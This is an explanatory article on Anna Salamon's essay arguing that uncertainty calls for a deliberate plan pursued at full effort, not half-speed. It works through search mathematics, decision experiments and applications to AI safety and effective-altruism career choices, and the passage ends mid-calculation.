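# Anna Salamon's "The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed" and career bets in AI safety

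## What did Salamon argue?

In *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed*, a short essay posted on LessWrong in January 2016, Anna Salamon argued that people who begin to doubt what they are doing often carry on with less effort, and that this is usually worse than any of the options they are torn between. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making where many members worry about advanced AI. Readers there and in related communities have since applied the essay to their careers.

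Salamon left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on the risks of AI. In 2012 she founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at residential workshops, with Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR had close ties to AI safety, the research, policy and organisational work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon writes that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for an AI safety institute. CFAR began running workshops again in November 2025 with part-time staff, after what she calls, in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), about five years of hibernation. CFAR's staff page lists her as president and chair of the board. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Kingsley and pregreene, announced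 an autumn workshop and referred readers to her earlier post for the workshops' aims.

### The hotel

The essay opens with a true story. Salamon was driving to a hotel in an unfamiliar city, and she knew it was many miles down a single road with no branches. After a long while, she began to worry that she had passed it. She kept going the same way for several more minutes, at 30 miles per hour instead of 60, while she wondered what to do.

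Then she went through her options, in a passage that Lizka (2023), in *EA & "The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed"*, quotes almost whole. If the hotel lay ahead, she would reach it soonest at 60. If it lay behind, she would reach it soonest by turning round and driving at 60 the other way. She could also check N more miles of road and turn back if the hotel had not appeared, which is probably what most drivers would do. That plan goes faster at 60 too. Suppose N is five. At 60 miles per hour the five miles take five minutes and at 30 they take ten, and at the end of them she knows exactly the same thing about where the hotel is. (Several readers objected that a slower driver sees more. Salamon replied that the road was empty, with no buildings on it, and that she had not been studying the scenery.)

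Her diagnosis is that her mind had averaged two courses of action. Maybe she should go forward and maybe she should go back, so she went forward slowly. In a comment under the essay she gave the sum, with a 75% chance that forward was right and a 25% chance that backward was:

0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 60 = 45 − 15 = 30 miles per hour, forward.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't help the driver choose what to do. She has good reason to weight *results* by their probability. She can estimate how long each plan would take if the hotel were ahead and if it were behind, then fully carry out the plan with the best weighted result. Averaging the *actions* skips this comparison and produces a speed that isn't part of any plan. At 90% confidence the average is 48 miles per hour, and at even odds it is zero, so the driver goes slowest when she most needs to find out where she is.

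In its general form, Salamon's argument concerns someone who doesn't know which of two pictures of the world is true, when each picture supports a different action. The person drifts into something in between *even though no weighting of the two pictures would recommend it*. Salamon does not object to a middle course that some weighting would recommend. Half-speed means continuing an activity with reduced effort because one doubts it, without having decided that reduced effort is best.

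### Other cases

After the drive Salamon started noticing hotels all over her life and, perhaps less tactfully, in her friends' lives.

Salamon had a document to write and wasn't sure whether she was a good enough writer or should get someone else to do it. She half-wrote it while worrying about whether she should be writing it at all. The worrying took attention away from the writing and used up time in which she could have settled the question. Another time, an old friend came to the door when she had work to finish, and she half kept the friend company while feeling bad about the work. Both options were good, but she didn't get the full benefit of either.

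In early 2012 Salamon was unsure that CFAR was worthwhile, so she "kind-of worked on it". This is her closest example to a career decision, but she gives it only one line. She doubted the value of the whole project, whereas in the document example she doubted her fitness for a task. She also had no equivalent of an odometer reading to show when she had gone far enough to judge. She does not explain what ended this period, but it was presumably short, since in her 2025 account she worked "really hard" on CFAR from 2012 to 2020.

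Unlike Salamon's other examples, the mathematics example does not involve reduced effort. A friend who was teaching her seemed to mumble exactly the words he did not expect her to understand. Salamon reads this as a compromise between saying the words and leaving them out. Mumbling was no use either way, because she would have wanted to hear a word she knew, and he could have explained or avoided one she did not. So people can compromise like this in almost anything they do, not just in how hard they work.

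In all of these examples the half-measure wastes time or goodwill, but a half-attempted parkour jump can injure someone. Duncan (Salamon gives no surname) reported that novices cannot safely try certain jumps because they are liable to abort mid-movement, after the last point at which stopping is safe. Half-attempting such a jump is apparently more dangerous than either completing it or staying put.

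Her last example is the start-up founder. People say that founders need an irrational certainty of success, since otherwise they would only kind of work on the company. If so, some people reach full effort by fooling themselves about the odds. Salamon's own remedies don't require this self-deception, since a driver who has resolved to turn back after five miles can drive at full speed without believing that the hotel is ahead.

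These are all anecdotes, some of them second-hand, and Salamon offers them as a pattern that readers might look for in their own lives. Some readers recognised it at once. One commenter, unsure whether to stay in a job or apply to graduate school, had put about a quarter of their full effort into each until their employer fired them. But people who recognise the habit in themselves are the most likely to comment, so the replies are poor evidence of how common it is.

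### What counts as full speed

Salamon wrote that she should have taken a minute to think through which way of handling the document was likely to be better. She should then have written it at full speed, tried to outsource it, or written with full force for a fixed period before pausing to evaluate.

The fixed period serves the same purpose as the N miles of road. Its end is a checkpoint, meaning a time or result chosen in advance at which one stops to decide whether to continue. A writer who has set a checkpoint can work for an hour without reconsidering, because she knows when she will return to the question. Otherwise she has to keep asking whether to continue, since no moment is a better time to ask than any other.

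In Salamon's essay, full speed means giving the chosen next step one's full working effort, whether that step is doing the work, testing it or deciding about it. The minute of thought counts, as long as she spends it thinking. So do handing the job to a better writer and running the timed trial, which tests whether she can do the job. Her advice is therefore broader than "always commit". The old saying "do it properly or not at all", which one commenter thought already covered the essay's point, leaves out most of what she recommends. Full speed also does not mean overwork. For someone unsure about a job, the next step might be to take Friday off and decide whether to resign.

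The comments show how much of this Salamon had left for readers to infer. One commenter joked that she had done the maths wrong and should have stopped. (At even odds, as above, the average is zero.) The commenter's serious complaint was that uncertainty often does mean one should stop and think, or hedge, and that cases like the hotel were rare enough that she ought to separate valid hesitation from invalid. Salamon agreed that it was valuable to think through scenarios and to build in safeguards in case one's picture of the situation is wrong. But she said "hesitation" could also mean "keeping most of my psyche in a state of roadblock" while kind of hanging out with a friend and worrying about a paper. She wrote that this was very different from concretely picturing both possibilities and working out how to get an outcome she would like in either. She added that she was not expressing the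 distinction well and asked whether it made sense, and the commenter said it did.

Salamon conceded that stopping briefly during the drive to choose a plan might have been sensible, if she could think better while parked. Stopping for longer would not have helped, because she had no GPS or other means of navigation. She could find the hotel only by driving in some direction, and she saw no point in doing that slowly.

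Salamon also said that people should often hedge, deliberately choosing an action that does acceptably well under several possibilities. The right action under uncertainty may well differ from what one would do if certain either way. Often, she wrote, it consists of running tests at full speed, one after another. She also mentioned betting "blue" every time in a guessing experiment while trying to form a better model of the sequence. Suppose that 70% of the cards in a shuffled deck are blue and the rest red. Always betting blue is right 70% of the time. Someone who instead bets blue on 70% of turns and red on 30% is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. That person has copied their uncertainty into their behaviour, much as Salamon did with the accelerator.

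An onlooker may not be able to tell a hedge from half-speed. Two people might each cut their working week to twenty hours because they doubt their jobs. One has decided to spend the other twenty hours trying out a different field until June, and she can name the possibilities she is allowing for and what she gives up to do so. The other made no such decision and has just been finding it hard to start in the mornings.

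However, a slowdown that nobody chose could still be the right one, and Salamon's argument doesn't rule this out in general. One reader suggested that she might have slowed down because of a sound model of the situation that she had not put into words. In a note added after the early comments, Salamon made the fairly modest claim that kind-of-working and its relatives are common and, in the usual case, mostly not very useful.

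### Why people do it

Salamon names the averaging but does not explain where it comes from. Her commenters had several ideas, all drawn from introspection.

One of them doubted that averaging was the right description. This person could not hold a single 50% belief. Half of their mind was convinced that the hotel was behind and half that it was ahead, and the two halves kept competing for control even after a decision. If so, a minute of thought followed by a choice will not always be enough, because part of the mind still rejects the decision.

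Another commenter thought people go at half-speed to relieve guilt. In this view, they often want to quiet the inner pressure to act more than they want to succeed at whatever prompted it. Driving on at full speed means ignoring a nagging doubt, and turning round may bring shame, but doing *something* in response to the doubt calms it, even if the action makes no sense. This fits the visiting friend rather well, since feeling bad about the work can pass for a kind of loyalty to it. A third reader wondered whether people avoid making a clear choice for fear that others will see them proved wrong.

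The only laboratory evidence anyone cited was a neuroscience paper by Gallivan, Logan and colleagues, *Parallel Specification of Competing Sensorimotor Control Policies for Alternative Action Options*, which was then a few days old. The commenter who cited it took it to show that the brain runs competing movement plans at once, in a sort of averaging. Eight people gripped a robotic handle that moved a cursor and reached for one of two overlapping targets, one 20 millimetres wide and the other 80. On some trials they learned which target counted only near the end of the reach. Halfway there the cursor jumped sideways, and the researchers measured how hard the hand pushed back about a fifth of a second later, too soon for a voluntary correction. People push back harder when aiming at a narrow target than at a wide one. When they did not yet know which target counted, they pushed with a force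 close to the average of the two. They could have been sure of a hit by using the stronger correction every time, so this averaging does look a little like driving at 30.

Later work makes the likeness doubtful. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, point out that a middling correction might balance the effort of a strong one against the chance of needing it. That would make it a hedge, which Salamon approved of. In one of their experiments, sixteen people learned to push against a sideways force when reaching left or right, and against the opposite force when reaching for the centre. Then both outer targets appeared, and people had to set off before knowing which was the real one. They headed for the middle. If they had been averaging the two outer plans, they would have used the push they had learned for the outer targets. Instead, their push was closer to the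 one they had learned for the centre, which suited the movement they were making. Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, had already found that people aim between two targets only at the slower speeds where doing so improves their results. The question may still be open, because the results of another reaching study, *Deciding While Acting* (2023), fit both accounts.

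Each reach in the Gallivan experiment lasted about six-tenths of a second, and the correction was a reflex. Whichever account is right, the experiment provides almost no evidence about why a person would spend months half-doing a job.

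## When is full speed the best response to uncertainty?

On Salamon's road, driving at half speed could only lose time. Any plan for finding the hotel is a route that goes some number of miles forward, some number back, and so on until she arrives. If the route is L miles long and she drives at v miles per hour, the trip takes L/v hours, so halving her speed doubles the time.

Only L is uncertain, because she doesn't know where the hotel is. Suppose, with invented distances, that she decides to check 5 miles ahead and then turn back, and that the hotel is 3 miles behind the place where she began to worry. She drives 5 miles out, 5 miles back and another 3, a total of 13 miles, which takes 13 minutes at 60 miles per hour and 26 at 30. If the hotel were 4 miles ahead instead, the trip would take 4 minutes at 60 and 8 at 30. Driving at 30 doubles the time wherever the hotel is, so it also doubles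 the average time, whatever odds she gives each location.

The proof assumes that she follows the same route at either speed, that driving fast has no downside (such as more risk or less ability to think), and that she is just as likely to notice the hotel at 60 as at 30. Most of the objections in the comments under *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed* are to one of these assumptions or to the idea that arriving early is all that matters.

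### Where to turn round

The odds should affect which way she drives first, but not how fast. Suppose the hotel can only be in one of two places, 5 miles ahead or 3 miles behind. If she tries ahead first, she drives 5 miles when she is right and 13 when she is wrong. If she tries behind first, she drives 3 miles when she is right and 11 when she is wrong. With a 75% chance that the hotel is ahead, going ahead first averages 7 miles and turning round first averages 9. The averages are equal when the chance is 62.5%. At 60% she should turn round at once, even though the hotel is more likely to be ahead, because the place behind her is nearer and takes less driving to rule out.

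Mathematicians call this the linear search problem. *Online Searching with Turn Cost*, by Demaine, Fekete and Gal, traces it to Richard Bellman and Anatole Beck, who each assumed that the searcher knows the odds for every location and wants the shortest search on average. A searcher who doesn't know the odds can instead look for a plan that guarantees a low limit on how many times further she travels than someone who knew the way.

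One of Salamon's readers described this version in the comments and suggested going 1 step left, 2 steps right, 3 steps left and so on, returning to the start each time. That plan becomes less efficient the further away the hotel is. If the hotel is just beyond 10 miles away, the driver covers about 142 miles, or 14 times the distance, and this rises to 24 times the distance if the hotel is just beyond 20 miles away. Other readers replied that each leg should be twice as long as the last.

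Doubling gives a limit of 9. Say the legs are 1, 2, 4, 8 miles and so on, in alternate directions, each followed by a return to the start. The worst place for the hotel is just past a turning point, where the driver has barely missed it. Suppose she turns back at 4 miles and the hotel is a few yards further on. She has driven the legs of 1, 2 and 4 miles out and back, she now drives 8 miles out and back on the wrong side, and then she drives 4 miles to the hotel:

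2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) + 4 = 34 miles, or 8.5 times the distance.

If she turns at a distance of D miles instead, the legs up to and including the next one add up to 4D − 1. She drives them all twice and then D miles more, so the total is 2 × (4D − 1) + D = 9D − 2, which is always a little under nine times D. (The hotel must be at least a mile away. If it could be ten yards behind her, a first leg of a mile in the wrong direction would already break any such limit.)

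Other growth rates do worse. If each leg is r times the last, the same sum gives a limit of 1 + 2r²/(r − 1), which is lowest at r = 2. Tripling the legs or lengthening them by half each time gives 10. According to Demaine and colleagues, Beck and Newman (1970), in *Yet more on the linear search problem*, first showed that no fixed plan can guarantee less than 9. But infinitely many plans guarantee 9, and *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search* (2018) ranks a more aggressive one above doubling on a measure of how quickly the searcher covers new ground.

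Demaine and colleagues also showed that if each turn is equivalent to driving an extra d miles, the best guarantee is 9 times the distance plus 2d, and the first leg should be d/2 miles long. So a driver who loses the equivalent of 2 miles at each turn should go 1 mile before her first turn, and one who loses 10 should go 5. People usually lose something when they change projects too, which is a reason to give the first one a proper trial before trying the next.

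All of this assumes that the driver doesn't know how likely the hotel is to be in either direction. Salamon thought it was probably ahead, so she could have planned a better search than one that is only guaranteed to take at most nine times the direct distance.

### Betting on cards

The guessing experiment that Salamon mentioned, in which 70% of the cards are blue, comes from *Lawful Uncertainty* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whose essays were the early core of LessWrong. He took the experiment from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who was describing work by Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards. Participants earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials, and they guessed blue only 76% of the time. At that rate they would be right on about 60% of trials and earn roughly $30, compared with $35 for guessing blue every time.

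Yudkowsky doesn't blame them for looking for a pattern, but he objects to them betting on their guesses. They could have thought "if I'm right, the next card is red", bet blue anyway, and watched whether the card was red.

One commenter there gave a general reason why mixing doesn't help. The average result of a random mixture is an average of the results of the definite strategies in it, so at least one of those strategies must do as well as the mixture. The exception is when an opponent can anticipate you, which was not the case in Salamon's story. In the search problem, an adversary who knows the driver's plan can put the hotel just past one of her turning points, but he can't do this if she randomises her plan. Demaine and colleagues found that the best randomised plan guarantees a trip of about 4.59 times the distance to the hotel *on average*.

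The case for always betting blue is sound, but the card experiment may be a poor guide to why people half-do things. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, had people choose between shapes 240 times, where one shape paid off 70% of the time. With two shapes, people tended to match the frequencies, choosing each shape about as often as it paid off, or do somewhat better. With three, they came much closer to always picking the best shape, and baboons on similar tasks did not match at all. Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match when it is easy to keep looking for a pattern. If so, they were pursuing a hypothesis rather than averaging two plans.

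Cards also differ from projects because you see each card whatever you guessed, so you learn just as much by betting blue every time. Someone who spends a year on one project learns little about how the other would have gone. When choosing between projects, it can therefore be right to try the one that currently looks worse, because that is the only way to find out about it.

### Dividing effort and withholding it

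Someone torn between two projects may do best to split her time between them. Working on one at half effort and doing nothing useful with the rest of her time is never the best plan, though it also looks like a compromise.

In this example with invented odds and payoffs, a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that project A is the right one and a 40% chance that project B is. Effort on the wrong project is wasted, and her full effort counts as 1. The table gives her average payoff under four plans. Its columns differ in how the payoff grows with effort on the right project.

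| Plan | Payoff equals effort | Payoff is the square root of effort | Payoff is the square of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 69% on A, 31% on B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Half on A, half on B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Half on A, nothing on B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

When payoff equals effort, each hour is worth more on A than on B, however many hours she has already put in, so she should put all of them into A. When payoff is the square root of effort, the early hours achieve the most, and a quarter of her effort brings half of the full payoff. After a while, another hour on A is worth less than a first hour on B, so she does best by putting about 69% of her effort into A and 31% into B. When payoff is the square of effort, half the effort brings only a quarter of the full payoff, so splitting is a bad mistake. One of Salamon's commenters had this last kind of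 case in mind when pointing out that plans with large upfront costs are worthwhile only if one follows them through.

Half effort on A alone comes last in every column because moving the idle half to B would add something in each case, and the researcher gains nothing by leaving it idle. This assumes that the work is at worst useless. If she suspects that it does harm, extra effort might make things worse. If she spends the spare half resting or thinking about which project to choose, she is dividing her effort three ways rather than withholding half of it.

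So it matters how quickly returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. On that curve, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and the researcher's best split is exactly 60 to 40. Matching the split to the odds, which loses money on the cards, is then the right policy. However, Cotton-Barratt was discussing the total resources that go into a problem, which may come from many people. One person dividing a week also loses time to switching, and the curve can't hold near zero effort, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

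Someone who divides their effort can also look slow while working at full speed. *Multimodal Search on a Line* (Coleman, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) studies a searcher with several detectors, only one of which can pick up the buried target, and she doesn't know which. With three detectors, the best method is to search each short stretch three times, once with each detector, before moving on. She always moves at top speed, but she advances into new ground at a third of that speed.

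### Slowing down to notice

The readers who would have slowed down to see better had a good objection to the general claim, even if it did not apply to Salamon's empty road. They rejected the assumption that speed does not affect what people notice.

Half speed is better in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A driver's hotel is somewhere on the next 4 miles. She has a 40% chance of missing it at 60 miles per hour and a 5% chance at 30. If she misses it, she has to drive 20 extra miles at the same speed.

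- At 60, the stretch takes 4 minutes and a miss costs 20 more, so the average is 4 + 0.40 × 20 = 12 minutes.
- At 30, the stretch takes 8 minutes and a miss costs 40 more, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 40 = 10 minutes.

If her chance of missing the hotel at 60 were below 30%, the fast drive would be better. She can also improve on both plans by searching at 30 and speeding up to 60 if she finds she has missed it, which cuts the average to 9 minutes.

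Coleman and Morales-Ponce (2025), in *Linear Search with Probabilistic Detection and Variable Speeds*, give a more general treatment. Their searcher always detects the target at the slow speed but has only a probability p of detecting it each time she passes at full speed. Their fast method finds it within 8/p + p/(2 − p) times its distance on average, in the worst case. That is 9 if she never misses and almost 14 if she misses 40% of the time. The slow method never misses, and its limit is 3 + 2√(2 + 2/v) + 2/v, where v is the slow speed as a fraction of full speed. At half speed this comes to about 11.9. So the slow method has the better guarantee once a fast searcher would miss the target on more than about 30% of passes. (That this matches the threshold in the example above is a coincidence.)

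Driving the whole doubling search at half speed would give 18. Coleman and Morales-Ponce get 11.9 because their searcher drives slowly only on new road and at full speed on road she has already searched. Their combined method, in which she also scouts ahead at full speed before turning back, is never worse than the slow method alone.

Biologists have studied the same trade-off in animals. In *Searching for Cryptic Prey* (1983), Staddon and Gendron modeled predators hunting camouflaged prey and found that the best search speed falls as the prey gets harder to see. In *A laboratory simulation of foraging behavior* (1984), Gendron and Staddon had people look for a target character on a computer screen, varied the display time and the background, and reported that the results supported the model.

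These searchers slow down so they can look more carefully. An editor who reads a contract at half her usual pace to catch errors is working at full speed in Salamon's sense.

### When the middle is worth something

One commenter argued that half speed could be best when a driver is waiting for news that comes at a fixed time, however far she has driven. Suppose the hotel is equally likely to be 8 miles ahead or 4 miles behind, and a friend will call in 4 minutes to say which. If she drives on at 60 mph, she will then be 4 miles from the hotel if it is ahead and 8 miles if it is behind. At 30 mph, she will be 6 miles from it in either case. The average remaining distance is 6 miles at both speeds, but the slower speed rules out the 8-mile drive.

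The case depends on the odds being even. With Salamon's 75% chance that the hotel is ahead, the average distance left when the friend rings is 7 miles if she stops and waits, 6 if she drives at 30 and 5 if she drives at 60. Half speed would still protect her against the worst case, but it would leave her a mile farther from the hotel on average than full speed. The same calculation applies if she is waiting for her own thoughts to clear, provided that driving fast doesn't interfere with her thinking.

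Someone who has to start reaching for one of two targets before knowing which one counts faces a similar problem, because their hand can still change course. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) use a mathematical model in *Hedging Your Bets* to show that heading between the targets can be the best movement while the person is still deciding.

A compromise can also be right when being near the target is worth something. Another commenter observed that averaging is a mistake if the aim is to reach the hotel, but could be correct if the aim is to keep the average squared distance small. Suppose an ambulance crew is waiting for a call from one of two villages 10 miles apart, with a 75% chance that it comes from the first. (The numbers are again invented.) If the harm from delay grows with the square of the distance, so that a drive twice as long is four times as bad, the crew should wait 2.5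 miles from the first village, where the average squared distance is 18.75, compared with 25 in the village itself. If the harm grows only in proportion to distance, they should wait in the first village.

Unfinished work is useful if someone can build on it. Some of Salamon's effort would have been useful if she had handed her half-written document to a better writer who could use it, but if that writer had started over, her work would have been wasted, like a drive that stops between two hotels.

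## How has the advice been applied to AI safety careers and projects?

Little has been written about how people have applied Salamon's advice to AI safety. Most of it is forum posts and comments in which people advise one another or describe their own experiences, and nobody seems to have followed up with those who took the advice. Economists and management researchers have studied some of the same choices more carefully, but not among people working on AI safety.

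Much of the forum material comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Many AI safety careers began in it. In April 2023, Lizka listed on the EA Forum several situations in which people seemed to be going at half-speed. Lizka had seen each more than once in the previous few months, but wrote the post quickly and was not sure that Salamon's averaging explained them all.

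### Lizka's cases

People who doubt that their job suits them, or that it is the most useful one they could do, often stay and put less energy into it. Lizka suggests that they instead set aside time to compare their options, run some tests, or ask their manager about changing the job. If it is a bad time to do this, they can set a date to reconsider and get on with the work until then.

Other people change their minds about which problem matters most. Someone who comes to think animal welfare is far more important than they had assumed might find it hard to switch, and instead make their current work slightly related to animals. Lizka thinks they should usually make time to work out which problem they should work on.

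Tired people who feel they ought to be working sometimes choose work-related activities that are a bit relaxing. These are less useful than proper work and less restful than proper rest, so Lizka recommends picking either work or rest and doing only that. But the compromise might help someone who can't otherwise let themselves take a break.

Lizka's remaining example is community building, which means recruiting, training or connecting people for a cause. Some people who were unsure of its value concluded that it should slow down. Lizka guesses that they should instead find out whether it should stop or change a great deal, even if community builders have to pause their work to investigate. If the investigation is unlikely to make progress, they should decide now and keep to that decision until they have new information. They can judge whether progress is likely by looking at how much their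 views have changed since they started thinking about the question.

A chemical engineer commenting on the post quoted a corporate motto that 10% of decisions need to be right and 90% just need to be taken. The engineer argued that if two projects look equally good, it probably doesn't matter much which one you choose, and time spent choosing is time not spent working on either. This is only true if more thought wouldn't show that one is better, since two projects can also look equal because you know little about either. The engineer put safety decisions in the 10%, and perhaps also decisions about projects that might do more harm than good.

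Lizka makes an exception for cases where speed itself causes harm. An organisation that grows quickly may overstretch its managers or lose a good team culture, so slower growth can be right. One commenter worried that readers might take the post as advice to develop AI at full speed and then reverse at full speed if that turned out to be wrong, and Lizka edited the opening in response. Salamon's hotel example is a poor guide to how fast to develop AI, because she could always turn round.

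Working reduced hours can also give someone time to decide. A person who can't drop all their responsibilities for a month might do the minimum that keeps their job running and use the freed time to think or to try a side project. The plan fails if they spend that time on something else.

### A community builder's doubts

The most detailed first-hand account is in a comment under Lizka's post. In the winter of 2021/22 the commenter, who worked in EA community building, went on a retreat run by people connected with CFAR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation) and Lightcone (the team behind LessWrong). The commenter came away with "pretty crippling uncertainty" about whether their work did more good than harm. They stayed in the job but put less energy into it, much as Salamon had worked on CFAR at half speed in 2012. They said this was bad for their work,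 their mental health and their relationships with colleagues.

Looking back, the commenter thought they should have stopped to investigate, committed to the job, or switched to another one. If they had committed, they could have planned to investigate after a fixed period or when they learned something new. They wrote that this was perhaps the most important advice they could give themselves at the start of 2022. Two other community builders, apparently in a similar position, messaged them privately after reading the comment.

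The retreat had intensified doubts they already had. Introductory EA courses seemed to produce people who went on to run more introductory courses. The job was also great fun, which made it easy to find reasons for doing it. They were unsure whether their targets, such as numbers of workshops and participants, had much to do with solving the problems that effective altruists care about. They also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the EA and AI safety communities would be bad for the world if those communities carried on in roughly the same form.

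If the same odds applied to this person's own work, and the possible good and harm were equally large and grew in proportion to effort, full effort would be worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the possible good on average. Half effort would be worth 1/6, and stopping would be worth nothing. If the harm would be three times as large as the good, full effort would be worth 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3 and half effort −1/6, so stopping would be best. Half effort is never the best option under these assumptions.

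Investigating would not have been easy. Other community builders, including more senior ones, mostly dismissed the commenter's concerns. There was plenty of money for community building, but the commenter knew of none for evaluating it. In November 2024 the commenter added a note that they no longer fully endorsed two of their criticisms, because they had since read good arguments for building a community around EA's general principles. An investigation in early 2022 might well have been inconclusive. The more realistic options were probably to commit until a set date or to leave.

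### Testing a research career

Suppose a software engineer who earns $130,000 a year is thinking of moving into AI safety research. She would need to do about 480 hours of research to judge whether she is suited to it. (These figures are invented.) She could find the time for this in several ways.

| Plan | Time needed | Pay lost | If she is not suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, on unpaid leave | 12 weeks | $30,000 | She goes back to her job |
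| Full-time, after resigning | 12 weeks | $30,000, plus $2,500 for each week of job-hunting | She has to find a job |
| One unpaid day off a week | 60 weeks | $30,000 | She goes back to five days a week |
| Eight planned hours every weekend | 60 weeks | None | She still has her job |
| Unplanned evening study, about 2 hours a week | 240 weeks | None | She may never find out |

A part-time test saves money only if she does it in her free time. Taking a day off work each week eventually costs as much as twelve weeks of leave.

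Compared with working at weekends, taking leave costs her $30,000 and lets her find out 48 weeks sooner whether she is suited to research. If there is a one-in-four chance that she is, leave brings her research career forward by an average of 12 weeks. That works out at $2,500 for each week gained, which is her current weekly pay. This could be a good deal if she has savings and thinks the work is urgent. If she has a family to support, she may reasonably prefer the weekends.

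Working on weekends could also take longer than the table shows. If she spends the first hour of each eight-hour session remembering where she was, she gets seven useful hours and needs 69 weeks. If she spreads the time over four evenings and loses half an hour each time, she needs 80 weeks. But some parts of research, such as waiting for an experiment to run or for a mentor to reply, go no faster full-time.

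In either case she should set her checkpoints before she starts, while she has no results to explain away. At 120 hours, which is 3 weeks full-time or 15 weeks of weekends, she might stop unless she has reproduced the main result of a published paper. At 480 hours she might send two researchers in the field a write-up of her own experiment, and apply for jobs only if at least one of them would want to work with her.

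The planned weekend test counts as full speed, even though eight hours is only a fifth of a working week. She might be just as enthusiastic about the evening study, but she has no date for deciding and doesn't know what result would change her mind.

### Founders who kept their jobs

People who start businesses face a similar choice. If founders needed the irrational certainty that Salamon mentioned in *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed*, cautiously testing a business while keeping a job would be a bad way to begin.

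Raffiee and Feng (2014), in *Should I Quit My Day Job?*, used a long-running survey of Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979 to study 2,198 periods of full-time self-employment among 1,093 people between 1994 and 2008. Some had first run the business alongside a paid job, and others had gone straight from a job to working for themselves. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education, family income and industry, those who had started alongside a job were a third less likely to give up at any given time. The comparison starts when each person went full-time, so the earlier part-time period does not count towards how long they lasted.

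Founders don't seem to need certainty to begin. In one survey, people with less confidence in themselves were less likely to go straight into full-time self-employment, but more likely to start a business while keeping their job. The survey did not measure how hard anyone worked, so it can't show whether the less confident founders put in less effort.

The result also leaves out everyone who started a business on the side and never went full-time with it. Some of them presumably found that their idea was bad or that they disliked running a business. If so, those who went full-time after a trial did better partly because the trial had removed the weaker cases. This fits Raffiee and Feng's explanation that people learn from the trial and quit their jobs only if it goes well. But people chose their own route, and those who kept their jobs at first may have had better ideas from the start. The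 researchers ran a statistical check for such unmeasured differences and found no sign of them.

Each extra year of a trial alongside a job cut the rate of giving up by 4.2% for people who scored fairly low on a test of cognitive ability, but by only 0.44% for people who scored fairly high. Raffiee and Feng had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that the lower scorers learn more slowly. If that is right, quick learners have little reason to make the trial long.

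Survival is also a poor measure of success, as Raffiee and Feng acknowledge, because someone can spend years running a business they should have closed. People who had founded several businesses tended to give up sooner, which the researchers think may be because experienced founders are quicker to drop a struggling business. The study supports testing a venture before depending on it, at least for ordinary American businesses. It provides little evidence about whether a founder or researcher who has gone full-time should carry on.

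### When to change approach

A researcher who has chosen a problem still has to decide how long to spend on each approach to it. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models this choice mathematically. The researcher can think up new approaches at a cost, and she divides her effort among the ones she has. Some approaches are flawed and will never work. A sound approach eventually succeeds, and sooner if the problem is easy, but she can't tell which ones are sound.

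In the model, someone who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach the same fixed amount of effort, then drop it for good. This is like Salamon's plan to check N miles of road, and the model also gives the best value of N.

If a researcher doesn't know how hard the problem is, failure could mean that her approach is bad or that the problem is hard. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach takes five months on average if the problem is easy and ten if it is hard. Wu's example has no units, so the months are only for illustration. The reward loses about a tenth of its value with each month of delay, and each new approach costs a tenth of the reward. Under these assumptions, she should work on the first approach for 10.6 months and then on a second for another 10.6. If neither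 succeeds, she should split her time between the two for nearly six weeks before starting a third.

When she drops the first approach, the chance that it is sound has fallen from 75% to 41%. After the second approach also fails, that chance rises to 43%, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem even a sound approach could easily have failed by the time she dropped the first one. This small rise doesn't make up for hard problems taking longer, so she expects slower progress on the first approach than she did when she dropped it. She goes back to it because a new approach also looks worse than before, and she would have to pay for a new one. During those six weeks she is still working at full effort, divided between approaches.

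A safety researcher might therefore do well to keep notes and working code for an approach she abandons, in case later failures give her a reason to return to it. The model is less useful for deciding when to leave a problem for good. Wu's researcher never stops trying new approaches as long as a hard problem can be solved, but she has no other problem to work on. Because a real researcher has other problems she could work on, she still needs a checkpoint for the project as a whole.

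Wu also considers an entrepreneur who shares the reward with an investor but does all the work of coming up with new approaches. The investor can't see what she is working on. She spends longer on each approach and tries fewer new ones than would be best for the two of them together. Suppose a new approach would add $10,000 to the expected reward and take effort that she values at $5,000. It is worth trying, but if her share of the reward is 40%, she gains only $4,000 and so keeps her current approach. She may be working at full effort the whole time. Researchers who share the credit with a lab or funder might be in the same position if they alone bear the strain of starting again, though Wu has not tested the model on real projects.

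### Sprint or invest?

How long anyone can afford to spend on these tests depends partly on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. In a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a first-year university student compared two ways of preparing. One was a sprint into technical research, worth 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. The other was to stay in education, build foundations and perhaps help to build the field, worth nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. At even odds, the averages are:

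- Sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Invest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25

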